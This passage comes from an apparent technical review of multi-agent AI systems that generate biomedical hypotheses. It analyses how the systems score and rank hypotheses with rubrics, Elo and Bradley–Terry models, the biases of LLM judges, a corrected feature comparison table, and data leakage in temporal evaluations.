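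But the models often missed the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, all six together would have missed fewer than 1%, based on their individual scores. They actually missed 16.7%. Some of these misses may be faults in the test, because a manual check of 40 planted errors found that two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Litvak found less overlap, with at least one system catching 93 of the 100 errors. Combining reviews also combines their false alarms, which neither study measured on the test papers.

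These results show how much a second model adds, but not whether a model is worse at reviewing its own work. To test that, researchers could have several models write hypotheses, identify the mistakes independently, and then have each model review all the hypotheses. If shared blind spots matter, each model should catch fewer mistakes in its own hypotheses than other models of similar ability do.

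A more capable reviewer may be more useful than one that is merely different. Teo and colleagues switched an existing review system from a GPT model to Claude Sonnet 4, and it caught considerably more contradictions. Their own system, running on the same Claude model, caught even more, so both the model and the reviewing procedure made a difference.

Search addresses a different weakness by supplying facts the model lacks. It greatly improved Co-Scientist's recognition of published ideas but barely improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model still has to interpret what it finds, which BioDisco's Critic failed to do with the 2025 paper on GPR153. If a model learned a false claim from published papers, a search may return more papers that repeat it.

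## Scoring and ranking hypotheses

An agent can use written criticism to revise a hypothesis, but the system also has to decide whether to keep the revision and which hypotheses to show the user. The systems base these decisions on numbers, which they obtain in two ways. In BioDisco and ResearchAgent, a language model scores each hypothesis against a rubric, or list of criteria. Co-Scientist compares hypotheses in pairs and raises or lowers their ratings based on the results.

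### Rubric scores

ResearchAgent passes its reviewers' ratings and comments to the writing model. BioDisco adds up the Critic's four scores and compares the total with a threshold to decide whether a hypothesis stays in the loop.

A simple sum gives every criterion the same weight and lets a high score make up for a low one. The first GPR153 hypothesis scored 4, 5, 4 and 4, totaling 17. A hypothesis with 5, 5, 5 and 2 would also total 17, although the 2 for verifiability means a laboratory could hardly test it. If the threshold were 16, both could leave the loop. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would keep the second hypothesis in the loop.

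A more basic problem is that language models tend to give everything similar scores. In the ablation by Ke and colleagues, the judge's significance scores for two versions of BioDisco had a standard deviation of 0.00. Practically all the hypotheses got the same score, so the scores can't help anyone choose between them.

A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. Language models generated hypotheses from research puzzles in recent preprints, and more than 5,000 of the preprints' authors provided usable ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. Three AI judges used the same rubric and scale. Their scores clustered in the upper middle, whereas the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

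When scores are this close together, a small change in the threshold can determine whether nearly all the hypotheses pass or nearly all fail. Minor details of the scoring procedure then matter more. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores affects which score the judge picks.

Comparing two hypotheses directly avoids part of this problem, because a judge that would give both a 4 still has to pick the better one. In Bao and colleagues' study, most methods that scored hypotheses separately were close to chance at predicting which of two a scientist would consider more novel. AI judges that compared the pair did better, but agreed with the scientist only 53% to 61% of the time.

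### Elo ratings in Co-Scientist's tournament

Co-Scientist's Ranking agent turns pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo developed for chess players. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, their ratings *R* give A's expected score:

*E*(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

If A has a rating of 1400 and B has 1200, the exponent is −0.5 and *E*(A) is 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 0.76. A should therefore win about 76% of the time. After the match, the program updates A's rating:

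new *R*(A) = *R*(A) + *K* × (*S*(A) − *E*(A))

Here *S*(A) is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *K* sets how far one match can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The table uses *K* = 32, a common value in chess.

| Result | New rating of A | New rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins, as expected | 1407.7 | 1192.3 |
| B wins, against expectation | 1375.7 | 1224.3 |

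A win over a higher-rated hypothesis changes the ratings about three times as much as a win over a lower-rated one, so a strong new hypothesis can rise quickly.

Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation, since 100 hypotheses form 4,950 pairs. Gottweis and colleagues therefore prioritize new and top-ranked hypotheses, and they pair similar hypotheses more often. They compare the top-ranked hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns about novelty, correctness and testability, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn. The scientist receives a list of hypotheses ordered by their ratings.

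Matching similar hypotheses helps find the best version of an idea, but it can make ratings less comparable across ideas. If hypotheses about inflammation are mostly matched against each other, and so are those about protein folding, the best of a weak group can get the same rating as the best of a strong one. Only matches between the groups can correct this.

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches, as *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) points out. Suppose two hypotheses start at 1200 and play each other twice, winning one match each. With *K* = 32, the winner of the second match finishes about 3 points ahead, although their records are identical. Elo ratings also don't include a margin of error. A hypothesis that has won its only match and one that has played 30 matches could both be rated 1216, but the second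 rating is much more reliable.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ke and colleagues criticise Elo for this lack of uncertainty estimates and instead use a Bradley–Terry model. They use it only in BioDisco's ablation, whereas Co-Scientist's ratings also steer the run itself. In its simplest form, the model gives each competitor a strength β, and the difference between two strengths determines the odds:

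log odds(*i* beats *j*) = β(*i*) − β(*j*)

The odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the logarithm is natural. This is the same curve as Elo's on a different scale, with one unit of β equal to about 174 Elo points. The 200-point gap in the earlier example becomes a gap of 1.15 in β, which gives odds of 3.16 to 1 and again a 76% chance of winning.

Elo adjusts the ratings after each match. A Bradley–Terry analysis takes all the results together and finds the strengths that make them most probable, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. It also shows how uncertain the estimates are. If one system beats another in 15 of 20 comparisons, the estimated difference in strength is 1.10 on the log-odds scale, or 191 Elo points, and the 95% interval for its chance of winning runs from 52% to 89%. With 150 wins out of 200, the estimate would be the same but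 the interval would narrow to between 69% and 81%.

Elo has a practical advantage when new hypotheses keep joining a tournament, because each update takes one line of arithmetic. A developer can also combine Elo with Bradley–Terry. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), experts compared AI-generated research ideas in pairs. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, converted the resulting strengths to Elo ratings for a leaderboard, and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

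Ke and colleagues also added a term for the order in which the judge read the two hypotheses:

log odds(*i* beats *j*) = α + β(*i*) − β(*j*), where the judge reads *i* first

If the two hypotheses are equally strong, only α remains. A positive α means that the judge favours whichever hypothesis comes first. The estimates in the table count a tie as half a win for each hypothesis.

| Criterion | α | Standard error | Chance that the first of two equals wins |
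|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.80 | 0.36 | 69% |
| Verifiability | 0.44 | 0.15 | 61% |
| Relevance | 0.08 | 0.14 | 52% |
| Significance | 0.07 | 0.24 | 52% |

When hypotheses were compared on novelty, the one presented first had an advantage equivalent to about 139 Elo points. It would win about 69% of the time against an equally strong hypothesis, though this estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 82%. It would still win 57% of the time against a hypothesis that was stronger by 0.5 in log-odds. Order had no clear effect on comparisons of relevance or significance.

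An Elo tournament with the same judge would credit these extra wins to the hypotheses themselves. The Bradley–Terry model can separate them out, but only if the comparisons are arranged to allow it. If the full system always came first, for example, the model could not distinguish the system's strength from the advantage of its position. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for correcting position bias, makes this point in general terms.

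### Whether Co-Scientist's ratings track quality

Gottweis and colleagues' largest test covered 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine but also in fields such as mathematics and physics. They divided each goal's hypotheses into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. For each group, they recorded the highest Elo rating and the average of the top ten ratings, then averaged both across goals. Both measures rose as the runs went on, with no sign of levelling off.

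This shows that the Ranking agent tended to prefer later hypotheses to earlier ones, but not how good any of them were. Every hypothesis starts at 1200, and if the winner of each match gains as many points as the loser loses, the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. Even if they were all false, the winner of the tournament would have a high rating. For the same reason, a rating of 1500 on a question about leukaemia doesn't mean the same as 1500 on a question in physics.

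A hypothesis's rating can rise indefinitely without any scientific improvement. Suppose that each revision is slightly more detailed than the last, and that the judge picks the more detailed version 60% of the time. Under Elo's formula, each revision would add about 70 points, so the tenth would be rated about 700 points above the original.

Including outside competitors makes the ratings easier to interpret. The comparison with single models on 15 expert-set goals, in which Co-Scientist eventually took the lead, also included the seven experts' own "best guess" answers. In a related test, Co-Scientist refined the experts' guesses, and the refined versions were eventually rated higher than its own hypotheses.

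The judge in these tournaments was part of Co-Scientist, which had used the same kind of comparison to develop its hypotheses. A fairer check used four other judges, two from OpenAI and two versions of Gemini, to rank Co-Scientist's answers against those of three competing models on the 15 goals. All four ranked Co-Scientist first on average. The lead is therefore less likely to come from one judge's bias, although all four could share a bias towards, say, proposals that look thorough. In a small blind test, human experts also preferred Co-Scientist's answers.

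Co-Scientist's developers also compared Elo ratings with accuracy on GPQA and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is the most direct evidence that the ratings measure something beyond style. This result may not carry over to research hypotheses, because a judge can often solve a GPQA question itself and favour responses that match its answer, while a new hypothesis has no settled answer to match.

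How the judge compares hypotheses also matters. In an ablation, Gottweis and colleagues replaced the Ranking agent's debate prompt with a simple request to compare two hypotheses. The debate prompt ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately and reduced the effect of presentation order. This supports the decision to reserve debates for the top-ranked hypotheses, where differences are likely to be small and a mistake changes what the scientist reads first. The improvement may not depend on having two opposing sides, since a debate also gives the model more text in which to reason. Asking a single judge to write an equally long analysis would test this.

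### Position, length and self-preference

The bias that Ke and colleagues measured is common in LLM judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four language models summarized each article, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a consistent judge would pick the same summary both times.

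When the judges had to choose a winner between summaries of similar length, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second. A developer therefore can't correct for position by assuming that judges always prefer the first item.

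Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't otherwise choose between two texts. They let the judge declare two summaries equal and had it reflect on each criterion before deciding, and together these changes reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. BioDisco's outside judge had similar instructions. It could declare a tie and had to judge and justify each criterion separately, but order still clearly affected its verdicts on novelty, so prompts of this kind may reduce the bias without removing it.

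Position bias is relatively easy to deal with because a program can randomize the order. Suppose a judge has BioDisco's α of 0.80 and a hypothesis would win 76% of its matches without position bias. With this judge, it would win 88% when it came first and 59% when it came second. With a random order, it would win 73% overall, close to the unbiased rate. The bias then mostly adds noise, which more matches can average out. Playing each match in both orders is better still, but doubles the number of comparisons.

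Length bias is harder to remove, because swapping the positions of two texts doesn't change their lengths. Before the researchers in the same study controlled for length, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons in which a judge picked a winner. The winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. After the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57% of the time. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

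Summaries and hypotheses are different tasks, but length may also bias comparisons between versions in refinement loops. BioDisco's GPR153 hypothesis grew from 21 words to 37 over three revisions, a larger increase than the average difference in length between winning and losing summaries. BioDisco limits its Scientist's initial hypotheses to 30 words but sets no limit for the Refiner. A word limit for both would make the comparison between the first and last versions fairer.

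Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over other models' output. It is difficult to measure because a judge may prefer its own text simply for being better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. The cause is also uncertain. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that judges favour text they find predictable, which would include their own text and that of similar models.

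Recent results on whether AI judges favour their own work vary between judges. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b both to write summaries and to judge them, and found no overall preference for its own summaries. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which introduces a system for generating research ideas, measured how much judges favoured systems built on their own model family. The bias was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, and larger for the more capable Claude-4.8.

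In an ordinary Co-Scientist run, self-preference should matter little, because the same Gemini models write all the hypotheses, so all benefit equally. It matters when the tournament includes another company's model or a scientist's idea. Bao and colleagues asked AI judges to rate the novelty of both the authors' hypotheses and AI-generated ones. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI's hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 and the authors' 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support such a gap. If Co-Scientist's Ranking agent has a similar bias, Co-Scientist's wins over the experts' best guesses are less impressive, and a scientist's good idea may lose in the tournament because of that bias.

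### How far judges agree with experts

Newer AI judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 domains. The average correlation between the experts' scores was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between the experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.59, while weaker judges scored as low as 0.43, for Qwen3.8-27B. *IdeaScientist* reports similar correlations for 50 proposals, with 0.56 between two experts and 0.51 to 0.59 between its three best judges and the experts' average. Using the average slightly favours the judges, because it removes some of the experts' individual quirks.

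These results support using AI judges where a developer would otherwise ask one expert. But the standard is low, since experts whose judgments correlate at 0.57 often disagree about which idea is better. GPT-6 Astra also did worse than the experts on soundness (whether an idea holds up scientifically), which was the hardest quality for everyone to agree on. Chen and colleagues found the widest gap between judges and experts on feasibility. The judges are therefore least reliable on the qualities that determine whether an experiment will work.

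Bao and colleagues' results are less favourable, with no judge's ratings correlating above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. The judges were older models, and the scientists were rating ideas derived from their own papers, which they knew far better than the judges did. The scientists also rated hypotheses like their own as more probable and more feasible, so some of the disagreement may come from attachment to their own ideas.

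Combining many comparisons makes the rankings more stable. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, two AI judges agreed on only 63% to 68% of individual matches, but their overall rankings of the competing models, calculated from those matches with a Bradley–Terry model, had a correlation of 0.92. Combining the matches largely cancelled out random errors, but it can't remove errors that both judges make. If both prefer longer hypotheses, for example, both rankings will favor models that write them. Individual hypotheses in a Co-Scientist run also play fewer matches than a model does in a benchmark, so their ratings should be less stable.

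### Optimising the score

An imperfect score is a bigger problem when a program uses it to select and rewrite hypotheses than when it only describes them. Ke and colleagues warn that self-evaluation and refinement may run into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. They say this could amplify the model's quirks and exaggerate how useful the system is in practice.

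When a program picks the highest-scoring hypothesis from a large set, selection alone makes it likely that the judge has overrated it. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.59 with expert opinion and a hypothesis scores two standard deviations above average. If the relationship is linear, experts should on average place it only about 1.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.35, the figure falls to 0.7.

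Refinement adds to this because the agents can adapt their hypotheses to what the judge scores highly. For example, BioDisco's Refiner receives the Critic's reasons for each low score. In Co-Scientist, the Meta-review agent's feedback draws on the tournament debates, so the judge's preferences can shape the next round of hypotheses, although Elo is not the direct optimization target, as Gottweis and colleagues note. If the judge gives higher scores to elaborate mechanisms, the agents will probably propose more of them.

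One remedy is to train a judge on expert opinion. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on pairs of hypotheses that scientists had rated differently. It outperformed leading judge models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists' preferences more often than human reviewers agree with one another. Such a judge would still reflect the preferences of the scientists whose ratings it learned from. These scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they considered likely to be true, and novelty affected their willingness much less. A system that optimized for their willingness would probably propose safe extensions of existing work.

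To test whether a rising score reflects better science, developers could also add hypotheses they know to be false, such as ones that unpublished experiments have ruled out, and let the Evolution agent revise them like the others. Better reasoning should expose some of the errors, or at least keep these hypotheses from climbing. If their ratings rose as fast as those of sound hypotheses, the improvement would be mainly in the writing.

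## The published feature table checked against the papers

Co-Scientist's Elo tournament is the most elaborate scoring method in the five systems, but the BioDisco table has no tick for it. Ke and colleagues published these ticks and blanks in August 2025:

| Feature | Co-Scientist | Intelliscope | SciAgents | ResearchAgent | BioDisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
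| Tool use | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Knowledge graph | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Search | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Reviewer | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Scoring | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

By this count, Co-Scientist has one feature, Intelliscope three, SciAgents and ResearchAgent five each, and BioDisco all six. The caption explains only one of the blanks, ResearchAgent's lack of live search.

### Co-Scientist's blanks

Four of Co-Scientist's five blank cells are wrong or depend on a very narrow definition. The Co-Scientist preprint (Gottweis et al.) appeared about five months before the BioDisco paper, and its opening diagram shows all four features. The diagram lists search and "additional tools" under tool use, and includes a Reflection agent that does a "full review with web search" and a Ranking agent that runs tournaments.

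The caption's definitions do little to justify the blanks for literature search and review. The caption defines search as searching "academic literature", and Co-Scientist searches the open web, but according to the preprint, the purpose is to find relevant literature to build on and cite. The reviewing agent is called Reflection, but it still fits the caption's definition, which covers any agent that critically appraises outputs.

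The blank for scoring is easier to defend. Ke and colleagues' text mentions Co-Scientist's Elo ratings as a method of "automated evaluation", which suggests that they saw the ratings as a way to measure the finished system. Their definition of scoring requires the scores to be used in refinement. Co-Scientist's other agents get their feedback as a written summary of why hypotheses won or lost, so one could argue that the summary is used to refine hypotheses and the ratings only to rank them.

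A tick is still fairer, because the ratings help decide which hypotheses the Evolution agent works on. ResearchAgent also has a tick for scoring, but its writing model receives written comments along with the ratings, and nobody has shown which of the two it responds to.

The fourth missing tick, for tool use, has no such defence. The only blank that the preprint supports is the knowledge graph.

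### What counts as a tool in Intelliscope and ResearchAgent

The caption defines tool use as "use of external tools" but doesn't list which tools count. In their ablation, Ke and colleagues use the term to mean the knowledge graph and literature search. By that standard, Intelliscope should have a tick, because it searches a knowledge graph for the pathway between two entities. ResearchAgent has a tick, probably because its program similarly retrieves papers and concepts from stored networks.

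Under a stricter definition that requires an agent to call the tool itself, ResearchAgent would lose its tick, because ordinary program code does its retrieval. Intelliscope probably wouldn't qualify either, since its graph search runs before its agents start work. The table should therefore mark both systems the same way.

The table leaves search blank for Intelliscope, which is probably correct. The abstract of *Automating AI Discovery for Biomedicine Through Knowledge Graphs And LLM Agents* says that the agents "extract supporting facts from literature", but it describes that literature as "embedded in a Large Language Model". This could mean that the model learned the papers during training, or that the program retrieves passages from a collection of papers that the developers converted into embeddings, and neither would be a live search.

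If the program uses a stored collection, it could show the user the passage behind each supporting fact. If it relies on the model's memory, it might produce a claim that no paper contains, so a biologist would have to look up every claim.

The abstract mentions neither a reviewer nor numerical scores, so those two cells rest on Ke and colleagues' judgement.

### The corrected table

SciAgents' ticks for multiple agents, the knowledge graph and the reviewer match its published design. Its graph also counts as tool use under the broad definition, so that tick is correct too. Neither of ResearchAgent's networks has labelled relations between concepts, but the caption doesn't require them, so its tick for a knowledge graph is generous but acceptable.

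The table below applies the caption's definitions to all five systems, using the broad meaning of tool use. Brackets mark cells whose only source is Ke and colleagues' table.

| Feature | Co-Scientist | Intelliscope | SciAgents | ResearchAgent | BioDisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tool use | ✓ added | ✓ added | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Knowledge graph | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
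| Search | ✓ added | – | (✓) | – | ✓ |
| Reviewer | ✓ added | (✓) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Scoring | ✓ added | (–) | (–) | ✓ | ✓ |

These are the reasons for the five changes:

| Changed cell | Reason |
|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, tool use | Its agents use web search and specialised AI models |
| Co-Scientist, search | It searches for articles during the run |
| Co-Scientist, reviewer | The Reflection agent reviews hypotheses |
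| Co-Scientist, scoring | Elo ratings help select hypotheses for further work |
| Intelliscope, tool use | It searches a graph, which counts as tool use in BioDisco |

Co-Scientist goes from one tick to five. Three of the six rows now have a tick for all five systems. The systems still differ in knowledge graphs, live search and scoring.

### BioDisco's claim to be first

The corrected table is consistent with BioDisco's claim to be the first system with a graph, literature search, reviewers and scoring in one feedback loop, but the advance looks much smaller than in the published table. Co-Scientist lacks only the graph, SciAgents lacks only scoring, and ResearchAgent lacks only live search, so BioDisco's contribution is to combine parts that earlier systems already had.

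A system outside the table narrows the claim further. Ren and colleagues' survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), which Ke and colleagues cite, describes DrugAgent, a 2024 system that predicts whether a drug acts on a given protein. One of its agents consults biomedical knowledge graphs, another searches the literature, a third supplies machine-learning predictions, and a fourth reasons about the results. So combining a knowledge graph with literature search in a team of agents was not new in 2025. But DrugAgent evaluates candidate pairs of drugs and proteins, and the survey's description includes no cycle of criticism and rewriting, so it isn't a counterexample to the full claim.

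Being first to combine four features matters only if they work better together. Ke and colleagues say that refinement and external knowledge improve novelty and significance by "more than the sum of their parts". Their pairwise comparisons do rank the full system first on both, but a system can rank first without any such synergy. The judge's separate scores for novelty point the other way:

| Added to the agents | Gain in novelty | Gain in significance |
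|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Refinement only | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The evidence that the combination is more than the sum of its parts is weak. If the gains in novelty added up, the full system would have gained 0.77 points instead of 0.48, though part of the shortfall could come from the scale, which ends at 3. The significance scores fit the claim better, but the extra gain is only 0.03 points, and scores for the full system's hypotheses had a standard deviation of 0.14.

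The corrections also affect how to read BioDisco's ablation. The 2025 abstract describes the reduced versions of BioDisco as "representative of existing agentic architectures". Co-Scientist is closer to the full BioDisco without its graph than to the agents-only version, which its entry in the published table would suggest. Ke and colleagues didn't test the full system without its graph. The version with tools but no refinement is a reasonable stand-in for SciAgents, at least in its scripted form.

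BioDisco's paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, with a revised abstract. In it, Ke and colleagues no longer describe BioDisco's reduced versions as representative of existing systems. They report that BioDisco did better on novelty and significance than its reduced versions and "generalist biomedical agents". Comparing BioDisco with other developers' agents supports claims about existing systems better than comparing it with parts of itself.

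### What a tick leaves out

Two systems can both deserve a tick for the same feature and still do very different amounts of work. BioDisco and Co-Scientist both search while they run, but BioDisco takes two to three minutes per hypothesis, whereas Co-Scientist spent two days on its question about gene transfer between bacteria. SciAgents and Co-Scientist both have a reviewer. In the scripted version of SciAgents, the user has to act on the criticism, while in Co-Scientist one review can influence how agents write and judge other hypotheses.

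A system can also score hypotheses without the scores having much effect. The GPR153 hypothesis reached 19 out of 20 after its first revision but still went through two more cycles. If BioDisco's early-exit threshold worked as described, it was at least 19, and only a perfect score could have ended the run early. The scores did affect the content of the next revision, because the Reviewer focused on verifiability, the only criterion without full marks.

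Such early exits may be rare. In their cost measurements, Ke and colleagues describe the full pipeline as having three refinement iterations, the maximum. A user could check by counting the hypotheses that leave the loop before the third round. If almost none do, the threshold could be removed without changing the results.

### A graded scale

Grades from 0 to 3 can record some of these differences. A 0 means the feature is absent, and higher grades mean it affects the run more.

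| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple agents | They work in a fixed order | The order is fixed, but an agent chooses some of the steps | Agents decide during the run who works next |
| Tool use | The program fetches material for the agents | Agents choose what to look up | Agents also use software that produces new results |
| Knowledge graph | Its links have no labels | Its relations have labels, and the system reads them at the start | The system also queries it when revising |
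| Live search | It supplies background | It also informs reviews | It also informs revisions |
| Reviewer | The user receives the criticism | An agent revises the hypothesis in response | The criticism also affects other hypotheses |
| Scoring | Scores only inform the user | Scores guide the revision or selection of a hypothesis | Scores also direct work to other hypotheses |

In most rows of the published table, a tick corresponds to at least a 1. For scoring, it corresponds to at least a 2, because the caption requires scores to affect refinement. A blank for scoring could therefore mean 0 or 1. A system might show the user a score for every hypothesis and still get no tick if those scores don't affect refinement.

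Below, a plus sign means "at least", and a question mark means the grade is undecided. SciAgents has two grades for multiple agents because only one of its two versions follows a script.

| Feature | Co-Scientist | Intelliscope | SciAgents | ResearchAgent | BioDisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple agents | 3 | 1+ | 1 or 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tool use | 3 | 1+ | 1+ | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge graph | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
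| Live search | 3 | 0 | 1+ | 0 | 3 |
| Reviewer | 3 | 1+ | 1+ | 2 | 2 |
| Scoring | 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 |

BioDisco no longer leads in every row. It has the highest grade for its knowledge graph, because its agents can query the graph again during revision, and it ties with Co-Scientist on live search. Co-Scientist has the highest grade in every row except the knowledge graph. Its 3 for tool use is based on AlphaFold, but its developers give only one example of that use, so the grade reflects what the system can do rather than how often it does it.

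A higher grade means that a feature has more influence on the run, which is harmful if the feature works badly, so the systems shouldn't be ranked by their total grades. For example, a mistaken review does more damage in a system where it affects every later hypothesis. The grades also don't measure how strong the evidence is. ResearchAgent gets only a 1 for its graph, although its developers measured what its stored concepts contribute, while BioDisco gets a 3 for a graph whose contribution is unknown.

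Some boundaries between grades are also debatable. BioDisco gets a 2 for multiple agents because its Reviewer chooses which sources to query, but someone who considers that choice trivial could give it a 1. Two people should therefore grade each system independently and publish a reason for every grade, so that developers can dispute them.

### Robin and Biomni on the same scale

Two other systems show how well the scale works outside the original five. Robin, FutureHouse's system for experimental biology, uses a team of agents. According to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates*, such teams search the literature, generate testable hypotheses and can analyse laboratory data.

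Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec's group developed Biomni. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) describes it as the first generalist biomedical research agent. Biomni plans a task, then writes and runs code to carry it out. Technology Networks reports that it has 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, covering 25 areas of biomedicine. Its developers chose resources that researchers commonly use in papers on bioRxiv, a server for early versions of biology papers.

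| Feature | Robin | Biomni |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple agents | 1+ | 0 |
| Tool use | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge graph | ? | 2+ |
| Live search | 1+ | ? |
| Reviewer | ? | ? |
| Scoring | ? | ? |

Biomni gets a 0 for multiple agents because it works as a single agent, although its developers used another agent to find tools when they built it. It would have had the only blank in the original table's multi-agent row. Its knowledge graph grade comes from *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, which credits it with reasoning over relations between genes, diseases, drugs and biological pathways.

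Even the graded scale is too coarse for Biomni's tools. Biomni and Co-Scientist both get a 3, but Biomni has far more tools and can analyse a dataset with standard software, then use the result to form a hypothesis. Counting tools would also be misleading, because an agent may use only a few of them. It would be better to measure how often tool results change the final hypothesis.

The table has no row for Robin's most distinctive feature, which is that it interprets experimental results and updates its hypotheses. Nature Asia reports that Robin also suggested follow-up studies of the mechanisms behind its findings, and that these studies identified possible new drug targets. The table's six features cover only the work before an experiment. A seventh row could cover feedback from experiments, with a 1 for systems that propose an experiment, a 2 for those that also interpret its results,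 and a 3 for those that then revise the hypothesis. Robin would get a 3, and BioDisco would get at most a 1 because its refinement loop ends before anyone has tested the hypothesis.

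## How the hypotheses have been tested

Researchers have evaluated the systems' hypotheses by comparing them with later findings, asking experts to rate them, and testing some in a laboratory. Most of the published evidence concerns BioDisco and Co-Scientist.

### Predicting findings that came later

A temporal evaluation limits a system to knowledge from before a certain date and checks its hypotheses against later findings. Ke and colleagues ran two such evaluations of BioDisco.

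The first used 134 examples from biomedical papers published in August 2023. Each example pairs the background of a study with the hypothesis that the study put forward. BioDisco wrote its own hypothesis on the same topic, and a model trained on biomedical text turned both hypotheses into embeddings. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

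A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. BioDisco's hypotheses had a median similarity of 0.68 to the published ones. As a control, Ke and colleagues compared published hypotheses on unrelated topics with one another and found a median of 0.34.

This control is too easy to beat, because almost any sentence on the right topic should be closer to the published hypothesis than a sentence about a different disease. If a paper proposed that blocking protein A slows the growth of lung tumours, "Protein A affects lung tumours" would probably score well, although it predicts very little. "Blocking protein A speeds up the growth of lung tumours" might score even higher, although it is the opposite of the finding. Comparing the published hypotheses with their own background texts, or with hypotheses from a single model, would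 have been a harder test. Without such a comparison, the 0.68 mainly shows that BioDisco stays on topic.

The second evaluation used 300 questions from TruthHypo, the benchmark of questions about how two biomedical entities are related. BioDisco wrote a hypothesis about each pair, and a classifier agent labelled the relation it implied as positive or negative. The label was correct for 90% of chemical-gene pairs, 82% of disease-gene pairs, and 83% of gene-gene pairs, or about 85% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

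This is a better test than similarity because a hypothesis that gets the direction wrong counts as an error. However, Ke and colleagues left out pairs with no relation because they designed BioDisco to propose relations, not to rule them out. BioDisco never had to decide whether a relation existed, which is often the harder question for a scientist. They also don't report a single model's score on the same 300 questions, so it is unclear how much of the 85% comes from BioDisco's design rather than the language model.

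### How answers can leak into the test

Leakage means that the answer to a test reaches the system through its training data, its search results or its prompt. The table shows the latest date of each source of knowledge in BioDisco's two evaluations.

| Source | Test on August 2023 papers | TruthHypo test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's training data | September 2021 | June 2024 |
| Knowledge graph | April 2022 | April 2022 |
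| PubMed search | December 2022 | December 2024 |
| Findings to predict | August 2023 | From the start of 2024 |

Some of BioDisco's correct answers in the TruthHypo test may be recall or retrieval instead of prediction. Ke and colleagues describe the relations as coming from literature published after 2024, but Xiong and colleagues, who built the benchmark, included papers from 2024. BioDisco could therefore have found some of the answers by searching PubMed, where its stated cut-off was December 2024. That date may be a misprint for December 2023, but BioDisco's default model, GPT-4.1, has training data up to June 2024 and could still have recalled some answers. Scoring the questions separately by publication date would help to show how many answers were affected.

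The test on the August 2023 papers is much less prone to leakage, because Ke and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and left eight months between the last searchable paper and the findings. Some leakage is still possible, since a finding may have circulated as a preprint before the paper came out. Scientists also write the background of a paper when they already know the result, so the background tends to lead up to it.

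The drawback of the cleaner test is that it uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than GPT-4.1. Testing a current model requires findings newer than its training data, and few exist when the model is new. Unpublished results avoid this problem, but only a laboratory that has some can supply them.

### Why a good idea can fail a temporal test

Even without leakage, a temporal evaluation measures whether a system can predict what scientists will publish, not whether its ideas are good. Ke and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can be valuable even if an experiment later disproves it. For example, a hypothesis that a common drug prevents dementia might be worth testing whether or not it is true.

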